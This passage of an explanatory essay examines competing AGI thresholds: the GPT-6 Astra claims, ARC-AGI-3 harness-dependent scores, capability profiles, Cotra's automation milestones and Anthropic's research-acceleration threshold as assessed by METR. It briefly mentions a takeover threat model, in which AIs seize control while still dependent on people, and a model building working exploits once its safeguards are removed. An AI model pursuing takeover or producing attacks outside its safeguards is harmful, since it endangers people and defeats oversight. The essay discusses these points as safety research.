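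Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan argued that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Pachocki partly anticipates this objection by proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". But companies would have to agree on how to weight the measurements, or on a separate cut-off for each.

Companies also can't compare their current figures directly, because they divide text into tokens differently and each measures loss on its own code. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second is inside the range that worries Pachocki. Davidmanheim warns that, for this reason, Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit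 than OpenAI's.

Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the difference caused by how each company splits text into tokens. The companies would also have to use the same test text, and an independent tester would have to keep it secret so that nobody could train on it. Without such a tester, a company that wanted to keep training would measure itself on data its rivals couldn't examine.

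The measure also poorly expresses how far AI exceeds people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models were better than people at predicting the next token. AI overtook humans by that standard long before it could do most human work.

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They suggest the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which would require a separate test. Kaplan's reply proposes outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators could check the measurements, but Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far superintelligence should be allowed to exceed human intelligence.

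## Did GPT-6 Astra reach AGI in September 2026?

OpenAI's president suggested that the company had just released AGI, two months before it proposed limits on superintelligence. The Microsoft clause was gone by then, so no contract required a panel to rule on the claim. Anyone judging it had to rely on the test results of one model, GPT-6 Astra.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman hedged more than the headlines suggested. At the press briefing on 3 September, he said of AGI's arrival that "it might be about this model", Fried reports. He left readers to decide but added "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", Siegler notes.

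Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, he said, but it had not worked out that way. His prediction is about where people set their own thresholds, so it could come true even if they never agree on a definition.

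"AGI has arrived," Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wrote on X on 6 September, congratulating OpenAI on Astra. But he had already declared AGI in March, when he defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* reports (Roytburg, 2026). By his own account, AGI had been achieved more than five months before Astra came out. His September post did not mention the billion-dollar test, and nobody has shown that Astra can pass it.

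Huang also had money at stake. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). He may still be right, but these ties are a reason to look for evidence beyond his word.

### How researchers responded

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but he did not name an example.

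Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her reason supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can show whether Astra is AGI.

The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists to Spotify and had to supervise it for three hours, but that is not evidence about Astra. He also argues that AGI would show up in real interest rates, which should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of economic growth that investors expect. These rates hardly changed when Astra was released. This is useful evidence about what investors expect, though they could be wrong about the model.

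Some researchers think the announcement came late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He considers language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system much broader abilities, because predicting text well requires knowing a lot about the world. On this view, Astra is AGI, and so were models from several years earlier.

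After using Astra, Ben Goertzel said that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark is weak evidence about whether Astra reached AGI, since a calculator also does only what its user could do more slowly.

The consultancy Forrester partly agreed with Huang. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies criteria that the firm had published in August 2025, so it could not have fitted them to the result. However, a system at its lowest stage of AGI only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, which most people would not call general. Forrester also concedes that Astra loses whatever it learns during a session when the session ends.

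### Four tests without a result

The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed for AGI. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed abilities. Astra appears to have no complete result on four of the best-known tests.

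| Test | What the system must do | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass as a person in conversation | Not run; earlier GPT models provide the evidence |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | Not run; some results on work tasks |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | Not run |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Complete at least eight | Not run as a set |

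Astra could probably pass a short Turing test, as Ethan Mollick says GPT-4.5 did. But a newer model won't necessarily do better, because its developer may have trained it not to pose as a person. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a harder version of the Turing test, the Turing-AGI Test, in which the judge can set any task without revealing it in advance.

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson wanted to replace tests of imitation with an employment test, which would measure progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. This is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter, but the commentator at Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI left its own test of economic work out of the launch materials. Astra would fail any version of the employment test that required most physical jobs, because it is only software.

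Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's house, find the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out how to use the coffee maker. Astra would need a robot body to take the test. If the robot dropped the mug, testers would have to determine whether the model or the hand caused the failure.

The ten tasks come from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed on odds of 10 to 1. Some of the tasks are ordinary, such as following a new film and laughing at the right moments, or mastering a new video game within hours. Three others require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. A system can fail only two of the ten, so it has to complete at least one of those three.

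Almost no well-educated adult could do that, and Forrester objects that such tasks describe superintelligence. The objection is fair if the list defines AGI. But the AGI Society calls success on eight tasks strong evidence of generality, and a system could succeed on fewer and still be general.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Brockman drew attention to a different test, ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series based on François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning.

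In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI systems stayed below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). ARC-AGI-2 has more complex puzzles, and the best entry in its 2025 competition scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Astra scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

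ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64×64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or what the controls do. Later levels combine what the player has discovered into harder problems. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for official tests and 55 private games for competitions. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

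The foundation that runs the benchmark tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Participants tried about nine games in a 90-minute session and earned $115, plus $5 for each game they completed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This is a stricter standard than the typical person's performance, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

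A system's score on a level depends on how its actions compare with the baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example in which the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, so it scores (10/100)², or 1%. The score for a level can't exceed 115%, and later levels count for more. A system could total 50% by completing every level with about 41% more actions than the baseline, so a 50% score doesn't mean that a system solved half the games.

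### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses (the software that surrounds a model during a test). Under the Standard harness, the model can write notes to itself but loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses older parts of a long conversation so the model can still use them.

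ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores come from different effort settings because each is the best result for its harness. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. Extra effort hardly changed Astra's score when the model kept its reasoning, but raised it substantially when the reasoning was lost, perhaps because the model then had to work out again whatever its notes left out.

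With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more action-efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now finds that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. But Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid people about $18 for each game they completed.

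### Which score is Astra's?

OpenAI had argued for the second harness before Astra came out. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the company says that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex already preserve reasoning and condense old conversations. Turning on the same two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any one company's settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

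The higher score is better evidence of what customers can get from Astra. It is also fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down.

The test would be nearly useless as an AGI threshold if it accepted any harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands Agents toolkit, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The higher score presumably came from the public games, so the two may not be directly comparable. Still, with an unrestricted harness, Claude Opus 5, which Huang did not hail as AGI, scores as well as the model he did.

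Tools raise a similar problem. In a third harness, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and planners for the games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human players had no such help.

The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares scores from different harnesses. It lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%, but the Sol and Opus 5 scores come from the Standard harness. Astra scores 62.7% under that harness, which is a smaller lead but still more than twice Opus 5's score.

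Even the 99.9% score would not establish AGI. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it says of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's small grid games require only a few of those skills, and they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems in life. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet.

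### Scores from 41% to 98%

Astra's other results vary widely. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of tasks across business applications. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer software, it scored 72.6% with partial credit.

Someone who thinks AGI is mainly about difficult reasoning could point to the first result, and someone who thinks it is about office work could point to the last. The three scores average 70.5%, but the lowest is 41.4%, so Astra would pass a 70% cut-off applied to the average but fail one applied to every test.

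Adding ARC-AGI-3 makes the verdict depend on the harness too. Astra's average across the four tests is 77.9% with the Provider Adapter score and 68.6% with the Standard score. It would count as AGI only with the Provider Adapter harness, even though its scores on the other three tests are the same in both averages.

These calculations also treat 70% as if it meant the same on every test. OpenAI's table covers six AI models but no people, so it doesn't show whether 41.4% is above or below what an office worker would score. OpenAI also revised five of the figures after launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

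### What counts as one system?

Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. A more capable internal model, not Astra, found the proof. Astra then translated it into a form a computer could check and verified it.

The AGI Society argues that abilities spread across several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them. So although the proof is good evidence about what OpenAI can build, it is weak evidence that Astra is AGI.

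A company could still combine several models into one system. If a product automatically sent each request to the model best suited to it, and customers could give it any task, it would be reasonable to judge the product as a whole. OpenAI's internal model was not part of any such product, so Astra customers could not use that model to prove theorems.

The scores in OpenAI's table come from several configurations of Astra, and no single configuration that a customer could buy earned all of them. For each test, OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting. It gave the model extra instructions for one coding benchmark. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. The public version refuses to create such attacks.

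A testable claim that Astra reached AGI would have to specify the model version, effort setting, harness, tools and safeguards, and every test would have to use that same combination. This could lower some of Astra's scores, but they would all describe one system.

The September scores are for the original GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether later or competing models are AGI. The day before Astra's release, Sam Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". By December, OpenAI's strongest public model was GPT-6.2 Astra, which competes with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4.

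The original Astra was also not clearly ahead of its rivals in September. In OpenAI's launch table, it scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7, Claude Opus 5 at 63.1 and Claude Fable 5 at 62.1. If Astra's score on that version had been high enough to count as AGI, all three Claude models would also have qualified, including Fable 5, which was already available in June.

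## What can replace a single AGI threshold?

One alternative is a capability profile, which reports each ability separately. People who called GPT-6 Astra AGI were instead using one word to sum up test scores that ranged from 41% to 98%. Another option is to set a threshold for one consequence, such as AI that can do AI research without people, rather than for general intelligence.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

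The framework that Burnell and colleagues published for Google DeepMind in March 2026 divides cognition into ten faculties. The last two in the table combine the other eight.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions, including control of a computer |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
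| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | Keeping information over time and discarding what is out of date |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, self-restraint and switching between ideas |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular fields |
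| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding appropriately |

Speed accounts for a tenth of the points in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score, but it does not count as a faculty here because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Testers would measure it separately.

Building a profile takes three steps:

1. Testers give the system a range of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability, and the set should vary in format and in difficulty for people. The tasks should stay private, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.
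2. A large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools.
3. For each faculty, testers calculate the percentage of people whom the system outperforms.

Suppose a system outperforms 80% of people on reasoning but only 15% on memory. Burnell and colleagues would call its memory a significant weakness and expect it to struggle with some real tasks. They would expect a system above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

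They also say that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but if people's scores on each pair of faculties correlate at 0.5, a system exactly at every median would outperform only about 9% of people on all ten. A system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would outperform at least 90% of people on all ten.

The framework is still largely a plan, and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good tests of other faculties are public, so the answers may be in models' training data. Google DeepMind is working with academics to build private tests.

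### How a profile turns back into a verdict

Each faculty in a profile still needs an overall score, so the problem of choosing weights recurs within each faculty. Perception covers vision, hearing and text, and a system with superb vision that couldn't understand speech might still score above the human median. Item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, would still reduce each faculty to one number, though Burnell and colleagues suggest it could produce more robust scores than simply combining the results.

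Their three readings of a profile are also thresholds. Whether a system is above the median on every faculty, for example, depends only on its lowest score. A system at the 60th percentile on nine faculties and the 49th on the tenth fails this test, and so does one at the 2nd percentile on the tenth, although the first is much closer to ordinary human ability. Someone choosing a system for a job can ignore the result and look at the scores, but someone who wants to declare AGI still has to rely on whether the system passed.

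A profile also doesn't establish which jobs a system can do. A system that can't plan would probably struggle with long projects, but Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to measure how such abilities relate to performance on the job. Burnell and colleagues advise anyone deploying a system to test it on the actual work too.

### AI that could survive without people

METR's Ajeya Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI. She proposed a different milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, a "completely self-sufficient AI population". To meet it, the AIs and the machines they control would have to be able to keep making more copies of the AIs indefinitely, even if every person suddenly died.

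At first, the AIs could run more copies of themselves on the existing chips by making their software more efficient. But they would also have to keep the power on and repair the data centers. To keep growing, they would have to use robots to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, turn the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Eventually they would need to invent technology that people don't have.

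This line is less arbitrary than a score of 80 on an index, because a population of AIs that can't replace its worn-out chips will die out, however intelligent it is. Strength in other areas can't make up for a missing skill. AIs that could do everything except repair the machines that make chips would eventually run out of chips.

Nobody can run the test itself, so evidence would have to come from parts of the supply chain. For example, a company could let AI run a chip factory for a year and record every time a person had to step in. Similar trials in mines, power stations and robot factories would help, although a one-year trial would miss a machine that breaks down after ten years. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the work and nobody is sure whether they could replace the few people still involved.

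The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability, because AIs that could run a power station might not have the robots to do it. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects companies to automate the AI supply chain soon after it becomes possible, and thinks anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future. She wrote that a self-sufficient population of AIs might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

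The milestone would make a poor trigger for safety measures. AIs would need to be self-sufficient to survive killing everyone, but Cotra warns that they might be able to take over while they still depended on people for physical work. Waiting for clear self-sufficiency would therefore be too late.

### What would happen without the researchers?

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) defines three stages of automation by what would happen if people stopped working in a field. She applies them to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips and power.

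| Stage | Effect of removing people |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output may fall drastically, but machines can still produce something |
| Parity | Output falls less than it would if the AIs were removed instead |
| Supremacy | Output rises |

Farming has not reached adequacy. Yields might fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because nobody would drive the tractors. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because yields depend on people and machines together.

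Cotra's definition of "full automation" of AI research is stricter than parity. It is met if the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a figure she calls arbitrary. Suppose a company's progress would fall from 100 units a year to 25 without its AI and to 30 without its staff. The company has reached parity because losing the AI would slow its progress more. But its research is far from fully automated, since losing the staff would still cut progress by 70%. Cotra says that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can double or triple their median forecast by changing the definition.

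Adequacy is hard to detect because no company would hand over its research to AI that could barely do it. In April 2026, Cotra thought that AI agents left to themselves would probably get stuck within weeks. A company could learn more by running a small trial in which AI agents get a research project, a computing budget and three months without human help, then comparing their results with those of a human team.

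For technology more broadly, *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) suggests measuring how far fields such as batteries and robotics advance in one calendar year, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. Anthropic uses a similar measure of AI progress in its safety policy.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Several AI companies have safety frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has separate thresholds for AI that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, help them develop new ones, sabotage important institutions, or automate research. None of these thresholds requires deciding whether a system is AGI.

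Anthropic can meet the research threshold in either of two ways:

- **Replacement.** Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

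Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and methods that are 3 times as efficient, which together make training 9 times as effective. Two such years would make training 81 times as effective, so a company that achieves this in one year has doubled the rate.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on observation of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future progress. After testing Mythos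 5.2 before its release, METR (2026) also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but METR was uncertain.

A company can act earlier if it relies on its expectations rather than on benchmark results. Benchmarks show how fast research was going when the company developed the models, so an acceleration is already under way by the time it appears in the results. But relying on expectations means outsiders have to trust the company's forecasts. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

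### What METR found at Anthropic

Five days before the announcement, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

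Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind the public part of this conclusion. They come from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across different methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
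| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main estimate is just below Anthropic's threshold, and the interval extends well to either side. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

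Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could instead argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate, though the internal models make this hard to believe.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the recent past. In an August report, Anthropic said its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of that report that the factor was 1.97. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about eleven days of progress at the old rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, although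 most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic had crossed it by November. She did not work on METR's investigation or see the redacted evidence. She also argues that individual researchers must have sped up far more than overall progress has.

Anthropic's example of an 81-fold gain in one year illustrates Cotra's reasoning. If computing power still grows 3-fold that year, methods have to become 27 times as efficient. That is three years of progress in one, because methods normally become 3 times as efficient each year (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). But researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI doesn't provide. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of progress takes 3², or 9, times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate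 to about 10 because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, close to her estimate, but this is weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and framing. It also said that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

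### Counting finished tasks

A company could instead measure the share of research tasks that its AI agents finish without help. Suppose they complete 45% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 25% six months earlier. That overall figure could hide large differences between kinds of task. If the agents succeed at 80% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 20% of those that involve designing experiments, describing their ability even within one company's research requires something like a profile, with a separate score for each kind of task.

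AI's success rate on tasks is easier to observe than the speed of a whole field, but a higher success rate doesn't lead to a proportional increase in speed. If a four-week project includes three weeks of waiting for experiments, AI that did all the other work instantly would still leave a three-week project, which is only a third faster. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give to AI. If they give better agents harder tasks, the rate could stay the same while the agents improve.

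### Are narrower thresholds easier to measure?

A narrower threshold can clarify what people are arguing about without being easier to measure. Anthropic, METR and Cotra agree on the question, unlike two people who define AGI differently. But to answer it, they must estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe, and then decide how much of the difference AI caused. A test of whether a system matches people on a list of tasks requires neither step.

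Unlike a cut-off score, a doubling in the speed of progress also requires an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal gains. If a company's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by ten points in each of two years, progress looks steady. But on an equally valid scale that makes each ten-point step twice as large as the last, the speed of progress appears to double. Anthropic could avoid this problem by naming one scale in advance.

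Some narrow thresholds are easier to test because researchers can run a controlled trial. For example, to find out whether a model helps people with basic scientific training make a known weapon, researchers could randomly give half the participants access to the model and compare the two groups on similar but harmless tasks. They can't run such a trial on Anthropic's history because it has no comparison group.

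Experience has made Anthropic more cautious about relying on thresholds. Anthropic says it reworded the research threshold in April 2026 after readers found it unclear. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company's capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic would have stopped training at a certain threshold unless it was sure the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this with more flexible responses, partly because competitors might not stop.

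Once the research threshold is met, the policy now calls for measures such as recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for threats. Wrongly concluding that a system has crossed the threshold therefore does less harm than an unnecessary halt would, but the response to a real danger is also weaker than a halt.

Narrower terms can also become vague once companies use them to describe their ambitions. In September 2026, Willison (2026) remarked that "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI, seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI".

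### The case for dropping AGI as a goal

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AGI is not a milestone concerned what happens once it arrives. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to researchers aiming for it at all. They describe six traps that AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word and assume that they share a goal.
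- **Bad science.** A vague goal makes claims hard to refute. A researcher can run an experiment without a clear hypothesis and later present the result as evidence of progress towards AGI.
- **Presumed neutrality.** Definitions that look purely technical, such as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, hide choices about which abilities are valuable.
- **Goal lottery.** Luck, money or prestige can make a goal popular without good scientific or social reasons. Researchers chase the top score on a famous benchmark even if it poorly predicts performance in real use.
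- **Generality debt.** Developers who call a system general can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it, which makes those decisions harder later.
- **Normalised exclusion.** Too few disciplines and communities take part in choosing the field's goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to include more people in choosing them. They don't regard disagreement as a fault in itself. People also disagree about privacy and fairness, and those disagreements reveal conflicting values that a single definition would hide.

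A defender of a single measure can reply that having many specific goals lets companies choose a flattering result. Suppose a model is no better than its rival but has a 5% probability of a convincing lead on any one test by luck. On ten independent tests, the probability of at least one such lead is about 40%. The company could advertise that test and ignore the others, whereas with one measure fixed in advance, it would have to report the result it gets.

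A single measure also lets people compare systems released years apart, and it makes forecasts easier to test. "The best system will score at least 80 by 2030" is easy to check, while "AI will be much better at many things by 2030" is nearly impossible to refute. A broad measure may also capture progress in areas where nobody thought to set a goal.

Critics can answer that existing single measures have often lacked these advantages. Companies can choose among indices, harnesses and effort settings, and revising an index can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Developers also train for a number once it becomes a goal. Chollet designed ARC-AGI to reward new ideas, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that it does more good than harm, because they think publicity turns it into another contest for the top score.

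Defenders could fix many of these faults by freezing the test, keeping the questions secret and naming the harness in advance. But the same precautions work for a narrow measure. An AI company could freeze a set of research tasks and publish its agents' success rate every six months. People could then compare results over time and check forecasts without referring to AGI. The advantages of single numbers are therefore only a weak argument for using one to represent general intelligence.

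The critics' proposal is also incomplete. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field needs a unifying goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is a better aim than a high score, but it is at least as vague as AGI, and people with different values will disagree about whether researchers have achieved it. The specific goals would still need measures and, for some decisions, cut-offs.

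### A clinic and a training run

Suppose a clinic wants AI to phone patients after surgery, ask how they are and remember what they said last time. The clinic has percentile scores for two systems on four faculties.

| Faculty | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 99 | 70 |
| Problem solving | 98 | 65 |
| Memory | 30 | 68 |
| Social cognition | 55 | 72 |
| **Average** | **70.5** | **68.75** |

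System A has the higher average and is the only one that would pass a cut-off of 70, but System B is better at the two things the calls depend on most. Knowing whether either system counts as AGI would not help the clinic choose between them. The clinic should try B first, check separately that it understands speech over a bad phone line, and test it on supervised calls. The clinic might still buy A for planning staff rotas.

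Suppose an AI company has to decide whether to start a large training run on Monday. It has promised that once AI has doubled the company's rate of progress, it will not start such a run until outside experts have approved its safeguards. The experts have not finished their review. A profile of the strengths and weaknesses of the company's agents could help them, but the company still has to decide whether the promise allows the run. If the promise doesn't specify what counts as doubling, managers who want to start can cite the agents' weakest results, and those who want to wait can cite the strongest.

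The promise also has to specify how to treat uncertainty. If the company's evidence matched METR's main estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, a rule based on the central figure would let the run start, while one based on the top of the interval would stop it. A company that would rather lose a few weeks than miss a real acceleration should choose the second rule before it sees the estimate.
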